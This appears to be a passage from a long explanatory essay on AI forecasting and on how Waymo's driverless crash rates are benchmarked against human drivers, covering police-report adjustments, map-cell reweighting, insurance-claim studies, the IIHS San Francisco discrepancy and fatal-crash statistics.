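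Many AI results have arrived earlier than forecasters expected. Christiano said in 2023 that his own AI predictions had missed about equally often in both directions. In February 2022 he had given about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. By his estimates, this was much more surprising than the cars missing their deadline, to which he had given a 40% chance.

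The two misses are compatible because an olympiad tests only capability, while a robotaxi service in ten cities also needs reliability, permits, vehicles and customers. Similarly, Brooks was right about the spread of the service but too pessimistic about what the cars could do.

The cars are therefore a good reason to push back forecasts of when AI will do dangerous work unsupervised across the country, but not forecasts of when it will pass some difficult test. Like Karpathy, Christiano found the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" larger than it looks from outside, and he expects the same throughout machine learning. One commenter added that when engineers remove what everyone considered the main obstacle, they tend to find many smaller ones behind it.

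Christiano moved his AI forecasts slightly later because of the cars. In July 2023 he gave a 30% chance that AI would match the economic impact of cheap simulated human experts by July 2033. The lesson about slow deployment applies to this forecast because it concerns effects on the economy. But he had spent thousands of hours on the subject, compared with 10 to 20 on cars. Also, people in self-driving had tended to think his 30% for the cars was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought his 30% for AI was too low.

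A commenter who had worked on self-driving software went further and argued that the experts had been right about cars and that Christiano should now believe them about AI. The commenter gave a 90% chance that AI progress would become self-sustaining by the same date.

That argument depends on which experts you mean. The engineers who told Christiano his odds were crazy were right, but the executives on Brooks's chart, who worked in the same industry, were wrong. Christiano also chose the AI researchers because he respected their judgment, whereas the people he asked about cars were just those he happened to talk to.

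## How Waymo's crash record is compared with human drivers

Crash records are the best public evidence of how safely driverless cars drive. Waymo calculates that over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had. It calculates a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

Both figures come from the same formula:

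Reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human benchmark rate)

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo knows its own rate almost exactly, but researchers have to estimate the benchmark from police records, traffic counts and two adjustments. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* calls the human baseline the tricky part because people don't report every crash.

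### Waymo's crashes and miles

Since 2021, a federal rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. A company must report any known or alleged crash on a public road that caused injury, death or any property damage. The rule applies if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

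That is a very low threshold. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, each party's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Such a collision usually leaves a dent or a scratch. Human drivers often don't report minor damage, and NHTSA estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to police. Comparing Waymo's full list with police statistics would therefore make its cars look much worse than they are.

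Waymo's researchers tried to correct for this in their first large comparison, but couldn't. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used two estimates of how often San Francisco drivers have a crash of any kind. Police reports, plus an allowance for unreported crashes, gave 10.5 per million miles. Data from instrumented cars, mostly used for ride-hailing, gave 64.9. Because the two estimates differed by a factor of six, the researchers called the results for minor crashes inconclusive.

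Waymo now emphasizes crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which are more likely to be reported to the police. It counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. It leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked or made no contact with anything, because police databases don't count such vehicles either. For example, if a Waymo car stopped abruptly and two other cars hit each other while avoiding it, the crash would not count against Waymo, or against a human driver who did the same.

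The Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its data alone can't produce a crash rate. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles, broken down by small squares of the map. In December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that they knew of no other company that had done so. The comparison with human drivers therefore covers only Waymo, and good results for Waymo are not evidence that Zoox or Tesla drives as safely.

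### The human benchmark

In *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues built the benchmark for human drivers from state police records and government estimates of traffic. They kept only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operated, and divided the number of vehicles in crashes by the number of miles driven.

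To compare Waymo with human drivers, researchers had to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is like that of a single driver, because its miles don't include those of the cars it collides with. The average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

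For 2022, this method gave 3.98 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 1.24 in Phoenix and 1.54 in Los Angeles.

The researchers then corrected for injury crashes that people never report. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of all injury crashes, based on police and insurance data and a national phone survey. The researchers therefore divided the police-reported rate by 0.68, the share of injury crashes that police know about, which raised San Francisco's benchmark to 5.82.

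Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit every city. If San Franciscans report more of their injury crashes than other Americans do, 5.82 is too high. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes through June 2026 would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags don't include this correction, although people probably fail to report some of those crashes too.

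### Reweighting the benchmark toward Waymo's streets

A countywide average can also mislead because some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose people have ten injury crashes per million miles downtown and four in the outer neighborhoods, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 5.5. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, people who drove the same mix of streets would average 8.2, so 8.2 is the fairer number to compare with the fleet's crash rate.

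Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, did this calculation with real data. They divided each county into cells of about half a square mile and worked out the human crash rate in each. Their formula weights each cell by how much Waymo drives there:

Adjusted benchmark = sum over all cells of (Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ Waymo's total miles

In San Francisco, this raised the benchmark by 38% for injury crashes and 47% for serious ones, based on Waymo's driving through June 2024. The effects were smaller in Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the benchmark rose by 34% for injury crashes but hardly changed for serious ones.

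The adjustment can help or hurt Waymo, depending on where its cars drive. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, where people crash less than in the rest of the city, so the formula would have lowered the human benchmark. The benchmark rose as the service spread to the crowded northeast. The method is fairly crude, though, because Chen and colleagues couldn't use smaller cells. Police records are often imprecise about where a crash happened, and the traffic data leave out many small roads.

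Waymo added the reweighting to its published figures in March 2025 (Waymo, 2025). In San Francisco as of mid-2024, the two adjustments together raised the injury benchmark from 3.98 to about 8, roughly doubling the number of crashes expected of human drivers.

### Results from 7 million to 271 million miles

By the end of October 2023, Waymo's cars had travelled 7.14 million miles without a driver. Kusano and colleagues found that they had 80% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark for human drivers, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The 80% figure is based on only about four injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

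The team's next paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Since then Waymo has published updates on its website, including results at 170 million miles and figures through March 2026.

| Driverless miles | Through | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
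|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 80% | Not compared |
| 170 million | December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| 220.6 million | March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the first predates the reweighting. Waymo also began counting injuries of unknown severity in March 2025, which raised its reported crash rate.

The injury figure has barely changed since 2023, even though the fleet has moved into busier streets and new cities. Each row averages all of Waymo's driving up to that point, so it could hide recent changes. But subtracting the March totals from the June ones gives about 27 injury crashes in three months, against about 160 expected, an 83% reduction. The crash record is therefore good evidence that Waymo kept its lead over human drivers as it grew, but not that the lead is increasing, which matters to anyone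 who cites the cars as a sign of rapid progress.

The size of the lead depends heavily on the type of crash. These are the injury crashes through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
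| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Levy and Murnane's example of a hard task, the left turn across traffic, belongs to the first row, where Waymo's results are nearly its best. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. The published totals don't separate crashes where another driver hit the back of a Waymo, which the car can do little to prevent, from those where the Waymo hit the car in front.

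Comparing each crash type's share of the total is a way to check this pattern without using mileage. If intersection crashes fall by more than crashes in general, their share must also fall. In Waymo's figures, they make up about 40% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and 8% of Waymo's own. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares such shares for every company that files under the Standing General Order, using driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, and finds a difference in the same direction. This supports the claim that the cars are especially good at intersections, but it can't show that they crash less overall, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

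### Insurance claims as a second method

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on a comparison that uses liability claims instead of police reports. In a liability claim, someone else seeks payment from Waymo for damage or injury. The first version covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers.

A later version covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. In the actuarial paper *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) gives the counts as nine property-damage and two bodily-injury claims. These were 88% and 92% below the human benchmark, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage and 25 injury claims.

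Swiss Re based its benchmark on claims by drivers' home zip codes, weighted by how much Waymo drove in each, so it didn't need the 32% correction. Claims are also closer than crash counts to a measure of the crashes Waymo caused, because someone who runs into a stationary Waymo will rarely have a claim against the company. The similar results are reassuring because errors in police records can't explain both.

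Jang's paper also shows how much the crash rate depends on the choice of data. It matched 648 of Waymo's federal crash reports to 116 million miles, or 5.6 crashes per million miles. The Swiss Re study had fewer than 0.5 insurance claims per million miles. The first rate is about 13 times the second, but a headline about Waymo's "crashes" could accurately use either.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with people driving newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so modern safety features explain only a small part of its advantage. However, Waymo had only two injury claims, which is too few for a precise estimate, and three of the six people who wrote the study's first version worked at Waymo.

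### San Francisco's share of the result

Waymo lists its miles under "San Francisco Bay Area" and its crash rates under "San Francisco." Both labels must describe the whole Bay Area service, because multiplying the miles by the crash rates and adding the results to those for the other cities gives the published national total.

Through March 2026 the cars had driven 67.078 million miles there. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.70 per million, which comes to about 47 crashes. The benchmark was 7.25, or about 486 crashes. The June figures change the result very little:

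| San Francisco area | Through March 2026 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 67.1 million | 82.4 million |
| Injury crashes: Waymo | 47 | 55 |
| Injury crashes: expected | 486 | 553 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 90% | 90% |
| Serious-injury crashes: Waymo | 2 | 2 |
| Serious-injury crashes: expected | 30 | 32 |
| Reduction in serious-injury crashes | 93% | 94% |
| Share of all Waymo's avoided injury crashes | 62% | 59% |

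A 90% reduction means Waymo has one tenth as many injury crashes as the city's human drivers, a difference of one of Karpathy's nines by this measure. Allowing for chance alone, the June figure could be between about 87% and 93%.

The serious-injury figure is much less certain. It is based on only two crashes, so the 95% interval for the long-run average over that distance runs from about 0.24 to 7.2 crashes. Compared with the 32 expected from human drivers, that is a reduction of between 78% and 99%. The March interval was 75% to 99%. The cars almost certainly have far fewer serious crashes than people do, but the 94% figure is more precise than the data allow.

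Waymo has so few serious crashes that a single disputed case would also matter. It counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms a serious injury or death, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases in San Francisco would double its count there and lower the reduction from 94% to about 88%. Waymo's national figure of 95% is based on three serious crashes, two in the San Francisco area and one in Phoenix.

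San Francisco has an outsized effect on Waymo's national injury figure. Of the 707 injury crashes that Waymo said it had avoided through March, about 439, or 62%, were in the San Francisco area, which had only 30% of the miles. By June the area's share was 498 of 841, or 59%. Without the San Francisco area, Waymo's national reduction in injury crashes would be 73% instead of 82%.

This happens because the human benchmark is so high in San Francisco. In the June data it is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates vary much less, at 0.67 in San Francisco, 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. By these figures, human drivers are 3.4 times as likely to be in an injury crash per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo cars are only 1.2 times as likely. Crowded streets may raise the crash rate for human drivers more than for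 Waymo cars, or the San Francisco benchmark may be too high.

Airbag crashes are a useful comparison here because their benchmark isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo had about 26 in the San Francisco area, 84% fewer than the 159 expected from the benchmark. The area accounts for 37% of all the airbag crashes avoided, not much more than its share of the miles. So San Francisco is unusual mostly because its human drivers have about 3.5 injury crashes for each airbag crash, compared with 1.5 in Phoenix. This could be because the city has many pedestrians and cyclists and fairly slow traffic, so more injuries happen in crashes where no airbag deploys. It could also be because police there record minor injuries more thoroughly.

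The traffic estimate is another possible source of error. San Francisco's original benchmark used only 862 million miles of driving, compared with almost 25 billion in the Phoenix area. California uses a fuel-consumption model to fill in missing miles on small roads. If the mileage estimate were 10% too low, the benchmark crash rate would be 11% too high.

Even if the true San Francisco benchmark were half of 6.71, Waymo's cars would still have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the number avoided would drop from 498 to about 221. Estimates of how many crashes or injuries Waymo has prevented are therefore much less trustworthy than the percentage reduction.

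The benchmark also changes as the service expands. It fell from 7.25 to 6.71 in three months, which implies a rate of about 4.3 for the 15.3 million miles added in that time. This is probably because more of the driving took place in quieter areas outside the city, though Waymo may also have updated the human data. Waymo had about eight injury crashes over those miles, against 67 expected, a reduction of 88%. If suburban driving continues to grow, the "San Francisco" figures will become less representative of the city's own streets.

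### What the comparison leaves out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because its cars have driven too few freeway miles to compare. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, already provides human crash rates for freeways that Waymo can use later. Until then, an 82% reduction on city streets is weak evidence about driving at 65 miles per hour, where crashes are rarer but the cars have less time to react.

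The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day either. Waymo's cars did 40.5% of their San Francisco driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers, and crashes are more common per mile at those hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that adjusting for this would raise the benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 12% for serious ones, so leaving it out probably makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should. But they used human traffic data from 2016 and couldn't adjust for time and place together.

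A bigger limitation is that Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for judging what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, careful driver or the professional driver a passenger might otherwise hire. Waymo says it can't make those comparisons properly because nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk and there are no suitable public data for taxis and human ride-hailing. The reduction compared with careful drivers must be smaller than 82%, but these data can't show by how much.

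Injuries are also hard to compare because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could get hurt, while a Waymo is often empty. Waymo acknowledges that this accounts for part of the benefit, but says that injuries to people outside its cars count too and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

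Miles driven without a rider matter more if the question is how risky it is to get people where they are going. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no rider aboard. If the same share applied to all of its San Francisco driving, its rate would be about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a rider, which is 81% below the benchmark instead of 90%. This comparison is a little harsh on Waymo, since human taxi drivers also cruise without passengers. But someone who replaces a trip in their own car with a Waymo adds those empty miles to the streets.

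Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. The US had about 1.2 crash deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, so human drivers covering Waymo's total distance might have been involved in crashes that killed around three people. With so few deaths expected, one or two fatal crashes could change the result completely.

The totals also combine many versions of the software. Jang points out that each release can change the risk, so Waymo's software in mid-2024 was not the same driver as in mid-2023. Insurers have a similar problem with new cities, because a good record in San Francisco and Phoenix doesn't show how often the cars will crash in Boston. Both problems limit how well the past record can predict future crashes.

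Nearly all of this research comes from Waymo. Its employees alone wrote the 7.1-million-mile comparison and the reweighting paper, and the benchmark's two lead authors also worked there. The company therefore designed the test, supplied the mileage and evaluated the results. Peer-reviewed journals have published the main papers, and Waymo releases its crash lists, its mileage by map cell and the human data, so other researchers can redo the calculations with different assumptions. Hiding a serious crash would also break a federal reporting rule, which Cruise was heavily penalized for breaking.

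In *Building Scientific Consensus*, Scanlon and colleagues warn that a company with a lot of data can try many comparisons and publish only the flattering ones. They recommend publishing benchmarks in advance, as Waymo did for freeways, and giving outsiders the data to check. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, praised Waymo for releasing its data. The institute has also done its own study of the cars.

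## Independent checks and the disagreement over San Francisco

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. In San Francisco the reduction was 35%, while Waymo reports about 90% fewer injury crashes there.

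The institute built its own human benchmark and judged the crashes itself. But it had to take the mileage and crash descriptions from Waymo, so the study is a check on Waymo's analysis more than on its raw data.

### How the institute decided which crashes to count

The researchers began with 1,692 records that companies had filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, partly because General Motors and Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped 239 of these because the car was off public roads, a person was driving it, or they did not consider the event a crash, such as when a parking gate's arm touched a car. They dropped two more because the descriptions were unusable, which left 736.

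They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag, but usually didn't count those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. They also considered why a car had been towed, because a very minor impact can damage a robotaxi's exposed sensors and leave it unable to drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang's study of crash types, found 791 federal reports in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

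The answer was yes for 80 of the 736 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. The researchers counted the maybes, which makes the cars look worse. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million driverless miles by then, so their driverless crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 60% to 75%.

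The result depends on this filtering. The 736 crashes include 372 involving driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles. Comparing all 372 with police records would have made Waymo seem to crash 83% more often than human drivers, while counting only the 25 definite cases would have made it seem to crash 88% less often.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgment against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the rest. They concluded that they had probably counted too many crashes. But the last group is much larger, so police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 they counted. Their count therefore seems about right in total, though they probably misjudged many individual crashes.

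### Who hits whom, and how often the car is empty

Unlike Waymo's published totals, the institute's counts show which car hit the other in front-to-rear collisions. In two-vehicle crashes, driverless Waymos ran into the car ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

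The researchers thought that the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. They relied on descriptions that Waymo wrote, which is a weakness. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from similar descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of impact showed that the automated car had hit the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way based on the company's account.

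Jang therefore used the impact records for rear-end crashes. Every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so human drivers do each equally often. Driverless cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times as often as they were hit. Without Waymo's crashes the figure was 0.14, though it could be anywhere from zero to 0.45 because the other companies had so few crashes. Left turns across oncoming traffic, Levy and Murnane's example, made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, although Jang had to rely on the language model to identify them.

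Empty cars complicate any comparison of injuries, because about half of the driverless crashes in both studies involved a car with nobody in it. Jang found that someone was hurt in 66% of comparable human crashes but only 28% of driverless ones, a gap of about 38 percentage points. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share rose to 44%, which narrowed the gap to about 22 points. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash hurts someone. That figure doesn't apply to the difference in how often the cars have injury crashes, because driverless cars also crash less often.

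The institute's counts allow a rough estimate of that second effect. Someone was hurt, or may have been, in 15 of the 33 crashes with a passenger in the Waymo and in six of the 31 with an empty one. If actual or possible injuries had been as common in the crashes with an empty car as in those with a passenger, Waymo would have had about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Its reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would then fall from 75% to 66%.

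### San Francisco beside the other cities

The study gives no intervals for individual cities, but readers can calculate them from its counts. Its tables also separate crashes with a recorded injury from those without one.

| City | Driverless Waymo crashes | Miles (millions) | All crashes, compared with human drivers | 95% interval | Injury crashes | Other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
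| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer | 82% fewer | 74% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer | 78% fewer | 66% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer | 76% fewer | 12% more |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 274% more | None | 76% more |

The Austin result is based on two crashes, so it provides almost no evidence. San Francisco's result differs from Phoenix's by more than chance would easily explain.

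In San Francisco, though, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, close to its results in Phoenix and Los Angeles. San Francisco differs from those cities almost entirely in crashes with no recorded injury, where Waymo had 20 and human drivers would have had about 18, based on police records. The institute's 35% is therefore far below Waymo's 90% mainly because the two figures measure different things.

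The 76% is also imprecise because it is based on five Waymo crashes. Its interval runs from 43% to 92%, which includes Waymo's figure, so chance could account for the whole remaining gap.

The difference in the years covered probably matters little. The institute's data stop at the end of 2024, and Waymo has driven about four fifths of its San Francisco miles since then. But Waymo's national injury figure has barely changed since 2023, and its San Francisco figure was about 90% in the data through March 2026 and in the data through June.

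### Two benchmarks for one city

The human benchmarks differ much more. The institute put the human rate in the San Francisco area at 1.40 injury crashes per million miles in 2022. Waymo's benchmark for mid-2024, based on 2022 crash data, was about 8. The table shows how the three differences between the two benchmarks add up, and what reduction each would give at Waymo's current rate of 0.67.

| Human benchmark for San Francisco | Injury crashes per million miles | Reduction at Waymo's rate of 0.67 |
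|---|---|---|
| Police reports, whole urban area (IIHS) | 1.40 | 52% |
| Police reports, city only (Waymo's starting point) | 3.98 | 83% |
| With unreported injury crashes added | 5.82 | 88% |
| With extra weight on the streets where Waymo drives | About 8 | 92% |

The first row is unfair to Waymo, since its 0.67 includes minor injuries that people might not report to the police. But the choice of area makes the largest difference in the table. The institute used the Census Bureau's urban area, which includes Oakland and many suburbs, while Waymo's cars drove almost entirely in and around the city until the end of 2024. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider area a reasonable comparison, because people drive throughout it.

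Phoenix is a useful control because both teams used roughly the same area there, with about 25 billion miles of driving a year. They got almost the same human injury rate for 2022, 1.24 and 1.23 per million miles. In San Francisco, where their boundaries differed, the institute counted 8.2 billion miles and Waymo's researchers only 0.86 billion. The match in Phoenix is good evidence that the boundaries caused the disagreement over San Francisco.

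If both sets of figures are right, the city has about a tenth of the area's surface-street driving but three tenths of its vehicles in injury crashes. That would make a mile in the city about 3.6 times as risky as one in the rest of the area. Crowded streets could explain much of this difference, but it is large, and an underestimate of the city's mileage would also inflate it. Neither study can determine how much each contributes.

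The wider area is a poor match for a fleet that mostly drove in the city, so Waymo's choice of boundary is better on this point. Its other two adjustments are also defensible, but they have a much smaller effect, raising the reduction from 83% to 92%. Readers who distrust those two adjustments can use the 83% figure.

### Unreported fender benders

The benchmark's area doesn't explain why crashes without injuries look so different in San Francisco. A likely cause is that the police there record fewer of them. In June 2025 Waymo (2025) stopped showing its comparison for police-reported crashes, saying that California's police data systematically miss crashes that damage only property. Leaving out these crashes makes the human benchmark too low, so Waymo's cars look worse by comparison.

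The institute's data fit this explanation. In the San Francisco area, 53% of vehicles in police-reported crashes were in injury crashes, compared with 44% in Los Angeles, 41% in Austin and 29% in Phoenix. One would expect a high share where police reports leave out many minor crashes. Part of Phoenix's low share comes from the law, because Arizona requires reports at $300 of damage, while California's threshold is $1,000.

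But Waymo had 71% fewer crashes in Los Angeles, which is also in California, so a statewide problem can't explain the difference between Los Angeles and San Francisco. If police in the San Francisco area had recorded minor crashes in the same proportion as police in Los Angeles, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would rise from 35% to only 47%. At Phoenix's proportion, it would be 64%.

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may account for the 35%. This is a conjecture, since nobody has measured how many minor crashes go unreported in San Francisco. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst's Office's *Economic Costs and Fiscal Impacts of Traffic Collisions in San Francisco* (2025) applies a national rate of 53.2% to the city. A high share of injuries could also have a different cause,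 such as more people walking and cycling.

The mileage data may also have made Waymo's safety advantage look smaller than it was. Official estimates of surface-street driving in the San Francisco area jumped 29% in 2024, while the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes fell by 4%. That made human drivers seem much safer in the year when Waymo drove 84% of the San Francisco miles in the study. Matching each year's human crash rate to Waymo's miles in that year gives a 27% lower rate for Waymo. If the area's mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, the same calculation would give 41%. Teoh and colleagues noticed the jump and suspected an error or a change in state reporting, but said their overall conclusions didn't depend on it.

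The 35% figure is therefore weak evidence that Waymo drives worse in San Francisco than elsewhere. Its cars had 42% more reportable crashes per mile there than in Phoenix, but about two thirds of the gap between the two cities' results comes from San Francisco's lower human benchmark. The study is much better evidence that Waymo has a real advantage in injury crashes, because a separate team found that advantage with a benchmark that was, if anything, unfavorable to the company.

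### An earlier comparison with Uber drivers

Two Berkeley researchers, Chen and Shladover (2024), had earlier compared driverless cars with professional drivers in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*. The comparison used reports that Uber filed with the CPUC and covered crashes of any severity on San Francisco's surface streets.

| Driver | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
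|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with safety drivers | 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | September 2022–August 2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | March 2022–August 2023 | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | June 2022–August 2023 | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

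Waymo's crash rate isn't meaningfully different from Uber's, since 14 crashes are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 8 to 24 per million miles. The comparison is also rough. Waymo and Cruise had to report every scrape and Uber's drivers probably didn't, which would make the human drivers look better. But Uber's miles cover only trips that began and ended in the city, while its crashes include any that happened there, which would make the human drivers look worse. Traffic was also unusual in 2020.

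The contrast between Cruise and Waymo is harder to dismiss. Both companies reported under the same federal rule, in the same city and at about the same time, but Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often per mile. The gap is too large to be chance, though some of it may reflect different hours and neighborhoods. Anyone who judged all driverless cars by Waymo's record in the summer of 2023 would have been wrong about Cruise, a few weeks before a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

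Cruise's own comparison was more flattering. It used a study of leased ride-hail cars in San Francisco, which estimated that human drivers crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 times per million miles. Cruise's record looks ordinary next to that rate. Chen and Shladover thought the estimate might be too high, because the study combined two datasets that may have counted some crashes twice. Estimates of how often human ride-hail drivers have minor crashes therefore differ by a factor of four, which is a good reason to rely on injury crashes instead.

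### Deaths

Fatal crashes matter most, but they are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to produce useful evidence about them. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show they were at least as safe as human drivers.

If cars cause deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *m* miles with no deaths is *e*^(−*rm*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, that chance must be no more than 5%. This happens when *rm* reaches the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so *m* is about 3 divided by *r*. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which requires 275 million miles without a death.

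A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo, with thousands of cars, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and must have passed 275 million within days.

But the calculation assumes no deaths, and at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. On the evening of January 19, 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour struck several vehicles stopped at Sixth and Harrison streets in San Francisco, killing a 27-year-old man. One of the stopped vehicles was an empty Waymo waiting at a red light, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. No driver in the Waymo's position could have done much about it, but the crash still belongs in the comparison because the human figures also include drivers who were hit while waiting at a light.

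Waymo's count of three serious-injury crashes through June 2026 includes fatal crashes, so its comparison probably contains between one and three fatal crashes, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes for any company in the federal reports through 2024.

RAND's rate counts deaths across all US roads, whereas Waymo's record counts its vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets, so the two aren't quite comparable. The institute's data are a closer match. Human drivers in the four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have had about six over Waymo's distance. Because this rate is higher than RAND's, it shortens the distance Waymo needs, but each fatal crash involving a Waymo vehicle lengthens it.

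| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at RAND's rate | Miles needed at the four cities' rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the four cities' rate, Waymo had driven far enough by June 2026 to show that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers if the crash at Sixth and Harrison was the only fatal one. If there were two, it was about 15 million miles short, and if there were three, about 80 million. At RAND's rate, it hadn't driven far enough in any of these cases. The record so far suggests fewer deaths but doesn't establish it, and Waymo says it needs more miles to test this.

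Waymo has also tried to answer the question with simulations. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but much weaker evidence than real miles, because Waymo built the simulation and a simulated car can't fail in ways that its designers left out. The software also couldn't avoid being hit from behind, as happened in January 2025.

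### Companies that can't be rated

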